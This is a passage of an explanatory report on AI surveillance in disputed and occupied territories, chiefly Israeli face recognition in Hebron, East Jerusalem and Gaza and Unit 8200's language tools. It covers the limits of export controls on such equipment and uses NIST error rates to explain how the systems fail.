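# AI surveillance in disputed territories and the limits of export controls

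## What a disputed territory is and how export controls work

Several governments use AI to watch people in territory that another state claims, that a foreign army holds, or where much of the population rejects the government's rule. Cameras compare the faces of passers-by with stored photographs, software transcribes and searches phone calls, and databases link permits, addresses, journeys and family ties. The armies and police forces that run these systems often buy much of the equipment, software and computing power abroad.

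Export controls are laws that let a supplier's government stop an export sale or attach conditions to it. Governments created them to keep weapons and their parts away from enemies. Since the early 2010s, some have also tried to use them to protect people from surveillance, with mixed results. To follow the arguments about this, readers need to know what kind of place the equipment goes to and how a licensing office handles a sale.

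### Three kinds of contested region

"Contested region" is a convenient umbrella term for all of these places, but the law treats them very differently.

Occupation has the clearest definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes it in *International humanitarian law and policy on Occupation* as effective control that a state exercises, without consent, over territory to which it has no sovereign title. The West Bank and Russian-held Ukraine meet this definition. The test is factual, so it doesn't matter what a government calls the territory. Russia calls Crimea Russian, and Israel's governments have long called the West Bank disputed, but the law of occupation applies in both. An occupier also doesn't need troops throughout the territory. Israel withdrew its troops and settlers from Gaza in 2005, but according to the International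 Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024), it kept duties there in proportion to the control it still had, for example over borders, airspace and the movement of goods. This matters for surveillance because a camera network lets an army control a town with fewer troops.

In Kashmir, the dispute is over which state owns the land. India and Pakistan each hold part of the region and claim more of it, China holds a strip in the east, and no international court has ruled on their claims. Western Sahara is harder to classify. Morocco controls most of it and regards it as Moroccan, the Polisario Front claims it for an independent Sahrawi state, and the United Nations lists it as a non-self-governing territory. Many international lawyers describe Morocco's presence as an occupation, as the UN General Assembly did in 1979, but Morocco rejects the term. An export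 licensing officer who asks which law governs a surveillance camera there will therefore get different answers from different sources.

Nearly every government recognises Xinjiang and Tibet as part of China, so the law of occupation does not apply there, although many Uyghurs and Tibetans reject Beijing's rule or the form it takes. A government that wants to stop sales to the Xinjiang police therefore has to argue from human rights rather than the region's legal status. This report covers both regions because researchers and journalists have documented the surveillance there so well, especially in Xinjiang.

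### What an occupier may do and what it owes

The main rules on occupation are in the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949. An occupier must restore and maintain public order and civil life, and must respect the laws already in force unless something absolutely prevents it. It must treat residents humanely, respect their persons, honour and family rights, and not discriminate against them by race, religion or political opinion. Article 27 of the Convention also allows it to take the control and security measures that the war makes necessary. The ICRC describes these rules as a balance between the occupier's security and the interests of the population and the ousted government.

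Watching people is not unlawful in itself. An occupying army may check identity papers and keep a list of people it suspects of planning attacks, but it has less freedom than a government does at home. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that works on the laws of war, warns against likening an occupier's rights to those of a sovereign, because occupation is provisional and gives no sovereignty.

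How far the security power extends to data is much less clear. *Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, concludes that the laws of war protect people from some of the harm that follows when an occupier holds their data, but give them no right to control the data. Privacy International's *On the Applicable Legal Frameworks and Regulatory Gaps* adds that lawyers have not settled whether personal data counts as property. If it does not, the old limits on seizing property do not protect someone whose phone records or facial data an army has copied. The ICRC has updated its Commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention, partly to help with questions about digital privacy and face recognition, but the commentary is guidance and does not bind courts or armies.

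Human rights law fills part of the gap. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Israel and the United States have argued that a state's duties under this treaty stop at its own borders, but the International Court of Justice rejected that view for occupied territory in 2004 and 2024. *Automating occupation* (2021), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, sets out the resulting test, under which an intrusion on privacy must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and must be necessary and proportionate. The article finds that, based on public information, Israel's face recognition in the West Bank appears to fail this test, even allowing for an occupier's military needs.

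That finding is provisional because it rests on partial facts. But secrecy does not help the army much, because a rule that residents cannot read is a weak legal basis for the cameras, whatever they turn out to do.

### What the 2024 opinion asks of other states

In December 2022 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, about the legal consequences of Israel's conduct in the territory it has occupied since 1967. On 19 July 2024 the Court held, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's continued presence there is unlawful because Israel has annexed large parts of the land and denied Palestinians self-determination. The Court treated the lawfulness of an occupier's presence as separate from the lawfulness of its conduct, so Israel still owes the residents everything the law of occupation requires. The Court did not consider Israel's conduct in Gaza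 in response to the attack of 7 October 2023.

The International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three, that all states must refuse to recognise the situation created by Israel's unlawful presence in the occupied territory as legal, and must not give aid or assistance in maintaining it. This obligation on other states is the important part for exports of surveillance equipment. The full text adds that states must distinguish between Israel and the occupied territory in their dealings, avoid trade that may entrench the unlawful presence, and "take steps to prevent trade or investment relations" that help to maintain it. The judges did not mention cameras, software or export licences in that passage.

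In its *Analysis of the advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), Switzerland's Federal Department of Foreign Affairs notes that such opinions do not bind states but describe law that does. It interprets "steps" on settlement trade to include measures short of a ban, provided they are robust enough to work. It also accepts that dual-use items (goods, software or technology with both civilian and military or security uses) could help to maintain the occupation if Israeli forces use them there, "depending on the relevance of the goods". Switzerland had exported about 55 million Swiss francs' worth of dual-use goods to Israel over five years. The department concluded that licensing officers could weigh the issue case by case under existing procedures, and that Switzerland needed to do nothing more.

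Much depends on the meaning of "relevance", which no court has defined for surveillance. A face recognition system at a checkpoint inside the West Bank seems a much stronger case than office computers for a ministry in Israel, because its whole purpose is to control residents of the occupied land. Shared cloud storage lies somewhere between the two.

The opinion concerns one territory, but its reasoning is more general because the judges relied on obligations that every state has an interest in enforcing, and on the Court's 1971 opinion about South Africa's presence in Namibia. The same reasoning plausibly covers Russian-held Ukraine, and some practice already supports this. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, cites an agreement among EU states to reject Russian travel documents from occupied parts of Ukraine and Georgia. The reasoning would not cover Xinjiang, where critics allege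 that the way China governs is unlawful, not its presence.

### Why residents have so little recourse

Palestinians in the West Bank cannot vote for the Israeli government whose army polices them, and the International Court of Justice found that Israel has largely replaced the local law in force in 1967 with military law. Palestinians can petition Israel's Supreme Court, which in 2004 ordered the army to change part of the route of its separation barrier, but they have to know what to challenge. *Artificial Intelligence, Cultural Rights, and the Right to Development*, a submission by the Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq, describes face recognition systems that store the photographs and biometric data of people who never knowingly registered. The submission is a work of advocacy, but on this point *Biometrics and counter-terrorism*, a report by the technology and migration researcher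 Keren Weitzberg with Privacy International, reaches a similar conclusion, that Palestinians under occupation have little control over how the authorities use their sensitive data.

The obstacles differ elsewhere. Lawfare reports that the European Court of Human Rights has held that Russian forces violated the right to private life in the parts of Ukraine they occupied, but Russia left the European human rights convention in September 2022, and residents cannot use it against abuses since then. Voters in Indian-administered Kashmir elected a regional assembly in 2024, but the police continued to answer to the central government's appointee. Sahrawis are still waiting for the independence vote that the UN set out to organise in 1991. In Xinjiang and Tibet, the Communist Party controls the courts and the choice of officials.

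If the people under surveillance cannot vote out the operator or sue it with much hope of success, pressure has to come from elsewhere, which is why so much attention falls on foreign suppliers and their governments.

### The security case

Governments that run these systems say they face violence, and they do. Israel began its barrier after a rise in attacks from the West Bank in the early 2000s, and Hamas's attack of October 2023 hardened opinion further. China points to attacks such as the one at Kunming railway station in 2014, which killed 31 people. India points to militants in Kashmir, who killed 26 people at Pahalgam in April 2025. Russia cites sabotage. These governments argue that a camera can pick out a suspect without a house-to-house search, and that automated checks put fewer soldiers in contact with civilians. Israel similarly says that its military AI in Gaza helps reduce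 civilian harm and that analysts check its output, a defence that Al-Haq reports and rejects.

Judges Nolte and Cleveland, who both voted with the majority, accepted that Israel has legitimate security concerns and has suffered numerous attacks from the occupied territory. Cleveland thought the Court should have given the threats more weight. The majority answered that security concerns cannot override the ban on acquiring territory by force.

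That answer rules out security as a reason to keep the land, but it does not settle whether a particular camera is lawful. Judge Nolte said that Israel's responsibility for specific conduct would need separate proceedings, with its security concerns carefully considered. The hard question is usually scale. A government that wants to record the face of everyone who walks to school or work has to show why watching named suspects would not be enough.

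### One sale through the licensing system

A firm in an EU country might receive an order from a foreign police force for equipment that intercepts traffic on a mobile phone network and software for one-to-many face search, which tries to identify a person by comparing their face with every face in a database. The contract might give the address of police headquarters in the capital, even though some of the equipment would end up in a town that the state occupies.

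The firm first classifies each product by comparing its technical details with the control list, the official list of items that need a licence before export. Much of the EU's list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement under which 42 states set common control lists for conventional arms and dual-use items. Its members added intrusion software and network surveillance systems in 2013. As Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) points out, each government decides whether and how to enforce the lists. Members change the lists by consensus, and they include Russia and India but not China, Israel or Morocco.

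The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation makes the lists legally binding. In the imagined sale, the interception equipment probably matches an entry, but the face search software probably does not. The software may still need a licence under a catch-all control, which covers unlisted items because of their intended use or user. Whoever classifies the items at the firm therefore makes one of the most important decisions before any official sees the order.

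The firm then applies to the licensing authority in its own country, sending the contract, the technical specifications and a statement in which the buyer declares who will use the items and for what. The authority assesses the end user (who finally operates the item) and the end use (what they do with it). Officials can ask their embassy about the police force, check whether other governments have refused similar sales, and consider whether the buyer might pass the equipment on. Under EU rules, they must also consider the destination's human rights record. Human Rights Watch argues that this duty is too weak because an authority can consider a bad record and still approve the sale.

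The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs lists grounds for refusing exports of dual-use goods, including a contribution to a state's conventional armament that raises regional tension, an earlier refusal by another state, and a breach of an international agreement. Face search software for a police force fits the first ground poorly, and the second applies only if another state has already refused. In *The Militarization of Technology*, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute conclude that export controls could reduce the risk of face recognition being misused but need to be combined with other tools, including human rights due diligence, in which a company continually works to find and prevent harm linked to its business.

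The authority then grants the licence, refuses it, or grants it with conditions, such as a ban on moving the equipment from a named site. For the imagined sale, that condition might be the best available outcome, but only if someone notices that, although the contract doesn't say so, some of the equipment is not going to the address in the capital.

Export controls become much weaker after delivery. The exporting firm must keep its records, and its own government can inspect them. To check the equipment's location against the paperwork, that government must send an official abroad, with the buyer's permission. Software is even harder to check, because the police can copy it to another town in an afternoon.

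Occupation also complicates inspections. Switzerland's policy of not recognising Israeli rule beyond the 1967 lines extends to official visits there in the company of Israeli authorities. A Swiss inspector would need Israeli authorities to accompany them to check a server in an Israeli army post in the West Bank.

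## Recognising faces at checkpoints: Hebron and East Jerusalem

Researchers have studied face recognition in Hebron and East Jerusalem more closely than in almost any other occupied place. In Hebron, a Palestinian city in the West Bank, the Israeli army scans people's faces at checkpoints and on the street. In East Jerusalem, which Israel annexed after capturing it in 1967, the police run a camera network covering the Old City. Soldiers have described some of these systems, but no outside researcher has published a test of one. Their likely errors are still fairly easy to work out, because face recognition follows much the same steps everywhere and a US government agency regularly measures its error rates.

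### From a face to an alert

The software first has to find a face in the picture. That is easy with a passport photo and harder with a street camera, which may show an empty road or forty people at different distances and angles. With video, the software also follows each face from frame to frame so it can use the clearest images.

It then uses a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Developers train the network on photographs of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. No single number corresponds to a simple feature such as the width of the nose.

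To compare two faces, the software measures how close their lists of numbers are. One common method scales each list to a length of one, multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. With invented two-number lists, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.96, a near match, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) score zero.

Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. Most of the industry relies on tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its report *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) gives the example of a woman called Marcia who walks past a camera. The software loses track of her twice, so it searches the database for her face three times. Two of the searches return someone called Mary as the closest match, with scores of 3.142 and 2.901 on that software's scale. The other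 returns Marcia, with a score of 4.498. With the threshold at 4.0, the software reports only Marcia. With the threshold at 3.0, it would also report that Mary had walked past.

When a score passes the threshold, the system takes whatever action its operator has set, such as sounding an alarm, showing a name on a soldier's screen or opening a turnstile.

A one-to-one check compares a face with a single stored face, usually the one on a card that the person presents. Passport gates work this way, as do some crossings from the West Bank into Israel. NPR reported in 2019 that Palestinian workers at these crossings put a card on a reader and look into a camera. The Israeli company AnyVision reportedly supplied the scanners, and Microsoft gave up its investment in the company in 2020 after public criticism, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track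 Palestinians*.

One-to-many search needs no card, and the person doesn't have to cooperate or know about the camera. But because the software checks each face against the whole database, it has many more chances to be wrong. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search through 10,000 faces has about a 1% chance of producing at least one, and a search through 33,000 has about a 3% chance. These figures assume independent comparisons, which is only roughly true. Operators can raise the match threshold as the database grows, but then the software fails to recognise more of the people it should.

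### How often it fails

Facial recognition software can miss someone who is in the database, or it can produce a false match by confusing one person with another. Moving the match threshold reduces one error and increases the other, so an accuracy claim that gives only one error rate is close to meaningless.

On good photographs, the best algorithms now rarely miss the right person or match the wrong one. In 2019 NIST reported that the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches through 12 million people, and it traced most of the remaining errors to ageing, facial injury and poor images. In later tests that also counted false matches, the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% with false matches in 0.1% of searches, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The software company Neurotechnology's *FRVT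 1:N Identification* quotes NIST results in which the best system had a 0.12% miss rate and a 0.3% false match rate on 12 million police photographs. The company's own algorithm missed 0.65% on the same test, about five times as many.

Ordinary commercial products are less accurate than the best ones. In one-to-one tests that the trade publication Biometric Update covered in March 2026, an Iris ID algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 on photographs taken at borders. It failed to match 1.08% of pairs of photographs of the same person, at a threshold that would accept one impostor in a million.

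People walking past a camera are harder to recognise than people posing for one. NIST reported this in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, the write-up of its first video tests. The gap has since narrowed a lot. Hom and colleagues ran new algorithms on footage from the 2015 tests and compared the best results from each year.

| Footage | Faces in database | False matches allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
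|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Press video of public figures | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The zeros are rounded, and the rows aren't directly comparable because each test used a different database and a different allowance for false matches. The press video was the hardest test. Hom and colleagues attribute this to heads turned away from the camera and to stored pictures that were unposed too. They also tested cooperative people filmed through long lenses. The software could recognise faces at 300 metres, even through shimmering air, but accuracy dropped sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

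A checkpoint where people stand in a turnstile facing the cameras is probably similar to the boarding gate, while a camera on a street pole is closer to the concourse. But the army's stored photographs may be worse than NIST's, because soldiers took many of them on their phones, in doorways and at the roadside.

### What the errors mean for the people scanned

Suppose that 10,000 people walk past a camera in a day and that 20 of them are on a watch list, a database of people whose appearance triggers an alert. The system finds 95% of the listed people and wrongly matches 0.1% of the other 9,980. It will raise 19 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so roughly one alert in three will point to the wrong person. If it wrongly matches 1% instead, it will raise about 100 false alerts, or about five for every correct one.

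The number of wanted people in the crowd matters as much as the software. With two listed people passing and a false match rate of 0.1%, the system would raise about two correct alerts and about ten false ones. In a town where almost nobody is on the list, most alerts will be wrong even if the software is very good.

Hom and colleagues describe the case of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. US regulators found that its face recognition system had produced thousands of false matches, and in 2023 they banned the company from using such systems for five years. Rite Aid's customers could at least complain to a regulator or shop somewhere else.

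The calculation is different where people can pass only if the software recognises them. If the software misses 1% of faces, it will refuse a resident who crosses a checkpoint four times a day, to go to work and back and then to the shops and back, about once every 25 days, or nearly 15 times a year. The chance of at least one refusal in a 30-day month is about 70%. At the 5% miss rate of the best algorithm in the concourse test, the software would refuse the resident every five days on average.

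Misses do not fall evenly on everyone, contrary to the assumption behind those averages. A person with an old photograph or an injured face will fail again and again, while a neighbour may never have trouble. A soldier can overrule the system and check an identity card by hand, so a miss may mean a ten-minute delay or a night away from home, depending on who is on duty.

Raising the match threshold reduces false alerts at a watch-list camera, but it locks out more residents at a checkpoint that admits only people it recognises. Lowering the threshold at such a checkpoint lets more residents through, but some will pass under another person's name. If the stored record also contains arrest orders, a resident whom the software wrongly matches to someone else could be arrested in that person's place. The army's system in Hebron appears to be used both to control passage and to identify wanted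 people.

### The Wolf systems in Hebron

A 1997 agreement divided Hebron between the Palestinian Authority, which runs most of the city, and the Israeli army, which controls an area known as H2 that includes the old centre. About 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live in H2. After a wave of stabbings and alleged stabbings in 2015, the army closed most of H2 to Palestinians who were not registered as residents. By 2019 UN staff had counted 21 permanently staffed checkpoints, six of them fortified with turnstiles, metal detectors and face recognition. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) is the most detailed public account of what the army has installed there.

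Its researchers interviewed 21 people in May and June 2022, seven in Hebron and 14 in East Jerusalem. They also drew on soldiers' testimony obtained through Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans, and verified 39 videos posted online. They had no access to the software or its databases. They did not survey the cameras in Hebron systematically because they feared for their safety. They chose not to approach Israeli officials during the research, and wrote to the government for a response on 19 April 2023, about two weeks before publication. The government had not answered by publication.

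So the account depends heavily on people who used the systems or passed through them. Their testimony is good evidence of how soldiers worked with the software, because several soldiers independently told similar stories. It is much weaker evidence of what data the computers exchanged.

Wolf Pack is a database of Palestinians in the West Bank. According to a former soldier and to press reports, it holds names, addresses, photographs, family members, permits and car number plates, and records whether each person is wanted by the Israeli authorities. A soldier who stopped someone used to phone an operator in a "war room", who looked the person up and said whether to let them go, hold them or arrest them. Palestinians could wait a long time for the answer.

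Blue Wolf put the database on soldiers' phones. A soldier photographs a face, and the app searches for it and returns a record. The Washington Post revealed the app in 2021 and reported that it flashes a colour to show the soldier what to do. Other press accounts say red means arrest, yellow means detain and green means let the person go. A first sergeant who served in Hebron in 2020 described the same three options to Breaking the Silence but did not mention colours. The army has not confirmed that Blue Wolf recognises faces, but Amnesty International cites four soldiers' testimonies and an instructional video in which the Israeli forces acknowledge the app.

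Soldiers built much of the collection. Commanders told them to photograph as many Palestinians as possible, and two soldiers said that the app ranked units by the number of faces they had captured, with prizes for the winners. The top weekly score appears to have exceeded 1,000. The Times of Israel, summarising the Post's investigation, reports an estimate that several thousand people were photographed in total. A single unit working at the top rate would have reached that total in a few weeks, so either few units came close to that rate, soldiers photographed the same people repeatedly, or the estimate is too low.

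Soldiers took some of these photographs during what the army calls intelligence mapping, in which they enter homes at night to record who lives there, without suspecting the occupants of anything. The general in charge of the West Bank ordered an end to the practice, but in September 2021 the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem published a video of soldiers lining up a family, including children, outside their home and photographing them.

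Red Wolf works at the checkpoints themselves, and Amnesty International was the first to report it. Amnesty's main source is an Israeli commander who served in Hebron, and two other soldiers with no connection to the commander corroborated the account. About ten cameras photograph each person who enters. If the software recognises the face, a soldier's screen lights up green before the person has shown any papers. If it doesn't, the soldier can match the face to an identity card by hand, and after enough crossings the software recognises the person automatically. Here too, the commander said, the battalion held a competition to enter the most new names.

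Residents join the database by crossing a checkpoint. The army had already photographed many of them. Aid workers and residents told Amnesty's researchers that in 2019 soldiers summoned people in H2 to Checkpoint 56, the main crossing on Shuhada Street, and took several pictures of each. People who refused could no longer reach their homes. The army also collects face images, fingerprints and iris scans when it detains people. None of this applies to settlers, who use other roads, and the databases contain only Palestinians.

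It is less clear what Red Wolf does when it fails to recognise someone. Amnesty International's full report says the system "may deny them entry", and also that it enrols unknown people on the spot. The accompanying press release, *Israel using previously-unreported facial recognition system to 'automate apartheid' against Palestinians*, is firmer and says that people not in the database are refused passage. The commander's account supports the more cautious wording, since it includes a soldier who can add people by hand.

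The link between Red Wolf and the other two systems is also an inference. The researchers made it because Wolf Pack and the Blue Wolf photographs seem to be the army's main up-to-date sources on Palestinians, and Red Wolf displays similar information. They called a connection highly likely, but treated it as fact in a later chapter of their report. The inference is probably right, since the army would otherwise have to keep a second set of records on the same people, but nobody outside the army has seen the connection.

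### What the cameras changed in Hebron

Some residents got through more quickly. Two, whom the researchers call Safaa and Hamad, said soldiers had identified them and let them pass without asking for papers. The commander thought that, "in theory", the system made crossing faster for people who crossed regularly.

Another resident, Eyad, described soldiers telling people that their names were not in the database and turning them away from their own homes. That could be the kind of miss in the worked example above, but it could equally be a missing record or a soldier using the computer as an excuse, and a person at the turnstile can't tell which. Two activists said that in earlier years residents without the right papers could sometimes rely on a soldier who half recognised them or didn't much care. Automatic checks leave less room for that, which is one of their purposes from the army's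 point of view.

The cameras are only one of the restrictions on movement in H2, and most of the others are older. The army bars Palestinians from parts of Shuhada Street, which would stay closed even without the software. UN staff found that the closure had turned a walk of 100 to 200 metres into a detour of about three kilometres. Face recognition adds the most away from the checkpoints, where soldiers used to need an identity card and a phone call to check someone's identity. In June 2022, a soldier scanned the face of an activist with the Hebron group Youth Against Settlements who was leading a tour. The activist says the soldier then handcuffed them, took them into an abandoned house and threatened to kill them. The scan may have helped the soldier identify the activist, but it doesn't explain why he thought he could act that way.

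When Amnesty published its findings, the army told The New York Times that it carries out necessary security and intelligence operations and makes significant efforts to limit the harm to Palestinians' routine. Asked about face recognition, it said, "naturally, we cannot refer to operational and intelligence capabilities". It did not deny that Red Wolf exists. In 2020, it had presented Hebron's surveillance on its website as a "smart city" project that would help soldiers respond to incidents faster and at lower cost.

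The army has published no figures on how many wanted people Red Wolf has found or how many residents it has wrongly stopped. Without both figures, outsiders cannot judge whether the gain in security outweighs the intrusion. Issa Amro, a well-known activist in the city, told The New York Times that the army doesn't seem to use the cameras to identify Israelis who attack Palestinians.

### Mabat 2000 and its cameras

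Shortly before 2000, the police in East Jerusalem began Mabat 2000, a plan to put cameras in as many streets of the Old City as possible. At first it was ordinary closed-circuit television, which officers watched live in a control room. In 2017 the Israeli authorities set out to add face and object recognition and automated watch lists. The Israeli research centre Who Profits, which investigates companies involved in the occupation, reported a budget of 400 million shekels (about 114 million US dollars) for the expansion.

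The size of Jerusalem's camera network is uncertain. In 2020 the city government told the newspaper Haaretz that it had 1,000 cameras, of which 100 sent pictures to servers that could analyse them. Who Profits counted 400 police cameras in the Old City in 2022. Amnesty International's press release gives the number of cameras only as "thousands". The figure of 100 matters most for face recognition, because a camera can only record unless its pictures are analysed. That figure dates from 2020, and the police have probably connected more cameras since.

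In 2015 a senior police officer, Doron Turgeman, claimed that Mabat 2000 had a 95% identification rate. He was speaking two years before the upgrade, so he may have meant officers recognising suspects on screen. He also gave no false match rate. In the first worked example, a system that found 95% of listed people produced 10 to 100 false alerts a day.

Counting cameras is easier than finding out what they do. In May 2022 Amnesty's researchers surveyed ten square kilometres of East Jerusalem on foot, using a panoramic camera that recorded their position, and estimated that there were one or two cameras for every five metres they walked. Researchers from Tampere University in Finland repeatedly surveyed Silwan, a Palestinian neighbourhood just south of the Old City. They found 243 cameras in one part of it, Wadi Hilweh, in December 2022, compared with 60 in a 2008 survey by the Israeli group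 Peace Now. The increase followed the spread of settler homes, and private guards and settlers own some of the cameras. Jawad Siyam, who runs an information centre there, said the police can get footage from those cameras too. He recalled a court using such footage in 2011 in a case that settlers had brought against him.

Siyam also said that the police often leave protesters alone on the day and raid their homes some days later, after identifying them from recordings. A Palestinian journalist said that protests on the steps of Damascus Gate, the main entrance to the Old City for Palestinians, had declined since the police built a watchtower there in 2018. Neither account shows that software identified the protesters, since officers can recognise people they know in recordings, but the difference may not matter much to someone deciding whether to join a protest.

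Palestinians have sometimes forced the authorities to take equipment down. In July 2017, after attackers killed two police officers near the Al-Aqsa mosque, Israel put metal detectors at its entrances. Worshippers refused to walk through them and prayed outside. They stayed outside when the authorities replaced the detectors with smart cameras, and two days later the authorities removed the cameras too. One protester told Amnesty's researchers that the cameras had served the same purpose as the detectors but were less visible. In Silwan, young people burned a pole carrying police cameras in 2021.

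### Who made the equipment

Amnesty's researchers could not establish who supplied the face recognition software used in Hebron and East Jerusalem. The New York Times later described Blue Wolf as home-grown. If so, its software needed no foreign export licence, and foreign controls could only have affected the hardware.

The researchers could identify some of the cameras, including dozens in and around the Old City from Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer. Some of these were on military structures and others on settlers' homes. The Tampere surveys recorded at least 37 more Hikvision cameras in Silwan, some belonging to police and others to settlers. Hikvision advertises some of the models as able to recognise faces on their own, and others as suitable for use with separate face recognition software. The researchers also found cameras from TKH Security, a Dutch company, including one on police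 equipment near Damascus Gate that resembled a model TKH recommends for reading number plates.

None of this proves that a Hikvision or TKH camera supplies pictures to Mabat 2000. The researchers identified the models by comparing them with marketing photographs, and described a connection as a risk. The risk seems substantial for a camera on a police pole inside the area Mabat 2000 covers, and small for one on a settler's balcony. TKH said that it had done no business with its Israeli distributor, Mal-Tech, for several years and had no current direct relationship with the Israeli security forces. Hikvision did not answer any of the questions.

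Distributors make sales harder to trace. Hikvision's cameras reach Israel through an importer, HVI Security Solutions, which claims more than 40% of the country's video surveillance market and says that police and security forces across Israel use its products. An export document for a shipment to HVI could truthfully name a private company as the buyer.

### Face recognition in Gaza

After war began in October 2023, the army used face recognition on a much larger population. In March 2024 The New York Times reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers, that the army was using it across Gaza. Officers first used it to look for the hostages Hamas had seized, and later also for anyone with ties to Hamas or other armed groups. Soldiers set up checkpoints with cameras on the roads Palestinians were using to flee south.

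The Israeli company Corsight supplied software for the programme, according to the newspaper. Corsight advertises that its software can recognise a face when less than half of it is visible. Officers said it struggled with grainy footage and hidden faces, and sometimes flagged civilians as wanted members of Hamas. They also used Google Photos, a free consumer service, uploading pictures of people they already knew and searching for the same faces in other images. Corsight did not comment, and Google said that its service does not identify unknown people in photographs.

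These complaints fit the results of NIST's 2024 video tests, which Corsight and ten other developers entered. On press footage, with turned heads and unposed stored pictures, even the best algorithm missed a fifth of the people it should have found. Drone and phone video from a war is unlikely to be easier to search.

The programme picked out the poet Mosab Abu Toha, who later won a Pulitzer Prize. In November 2023 he was walking south with his family when soldiers at a checkpoint called him out of the crowd, blindfolded him and took him away. Israeli officials told The New York Times that the software had matched him to a list of wanted people. He denies any link to Hamas, and the army returned him to Gaza two days later. The newspaper's account does not establish whether the software confused him with another man or correctly matched him to a list that wrongly included him. Better software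 would prevent such confusion, but it would also make people who are wrongly listed more likely to be arrested.

Cameras were also present at the sites where Palestinians collected food from the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a group backed by Israel and the United States. In July 2025 the Associated Press reported that, according to an American contractor working at the sites, some of these cameras used face recognition. The contractor said that American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched the footage together in a control room on the Israeli side of the border, and that the screen showed a name and age when a person of interest appeared whose details were already in the system. The company that ran the sites denied gathering intelligence.

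## Monitoring calls and messages with language tools

For most of the history of wiretapping, the number of available linguists limited how many people an army or police force could monitor, because someone had to understand the recordings. Software now transcribes, translates and sorts them, so a state can monitor the conversations of people it doesn't suspect of anything.

The best-documented example is Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. In 2025 the Guardian published two joint investigations of the unit with +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Chinese state laboratories are developing tools to monitor Uyghur and Tibetan speakers, but there is much less evidence that the police use them.

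### From a phone call to an intelligence report

A foreign spy agency usually has to tap a cable or break into a network to intercept a call, but an occupying army may already control the network. The Guardian's *A million calls an hour* (August 2025) reports that Israel has long intercepted Palestinian calls this way. AI has changed little about interception. The mistakes at this stage are in identifying the speaker, because a phone number belongs to a subscription, and the speaker may be the subscriber's brother or someone who bought the SIM card second-hand. Apps with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp, hide the content from anyone who only taps the network, but not from someone who has seized or hacked the phone.

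Storage has changed much more. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of people it classed as suspects. The unit therefore had to choose its targets in advance. With enough space, it could record almost everyone and choose later. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit typically keeps calls for about a month, and longer when it needs to. This lets officers listen to calls a person made before the unit took an interest in them.

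Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. It splits a recording into slices lasting a fraction of a second, measures the sound frequencies in each, and uses a neural network to predict the most likely words. Developers train the network mainly on recordings paired with written transcripts, so it works best on speech that resembles those recordings. It tends to replace unfamiliar names and slang with common words that sound similar. Traditional phone audio adds to these errors because it cuts out the higher frequencies that help listeners tell "s" from "f".

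Arabic is especially difficult for language tools. Its speakers mostly write in standard Arabic but talk in dialects with different vocabulary and grammar, and hardly anyone publishes transcripts of ordinary phone calls. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published by +972 Magazine in March 2025, reported a 2024 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, said that the language models available when the army began its work could process only standard Arabic. Public models have since become better at dialects, but fast, casual speech on a bad phone line is still much harder to transcribe than a news broadcast.

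Small transcription mistakes can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In Palestinian Arabic, *biddi* means "I want" and *biddish* means "I don't want". Developers usually measure accuracy with the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. If the software misses the last sound of *biddish* in a ten-word sentence, the error rate is 10%, the same as if it had misheard "um".

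+972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200 already uses small language models to transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew. This lets army commanders in the West Bank who know no Arabic read raw intelligence without going through the unit's language centres, but they can't tell when a translation is wrong. In October 2017, Haaretz reported that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic with a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer, and Facebook's software had translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police released him a few hours later.

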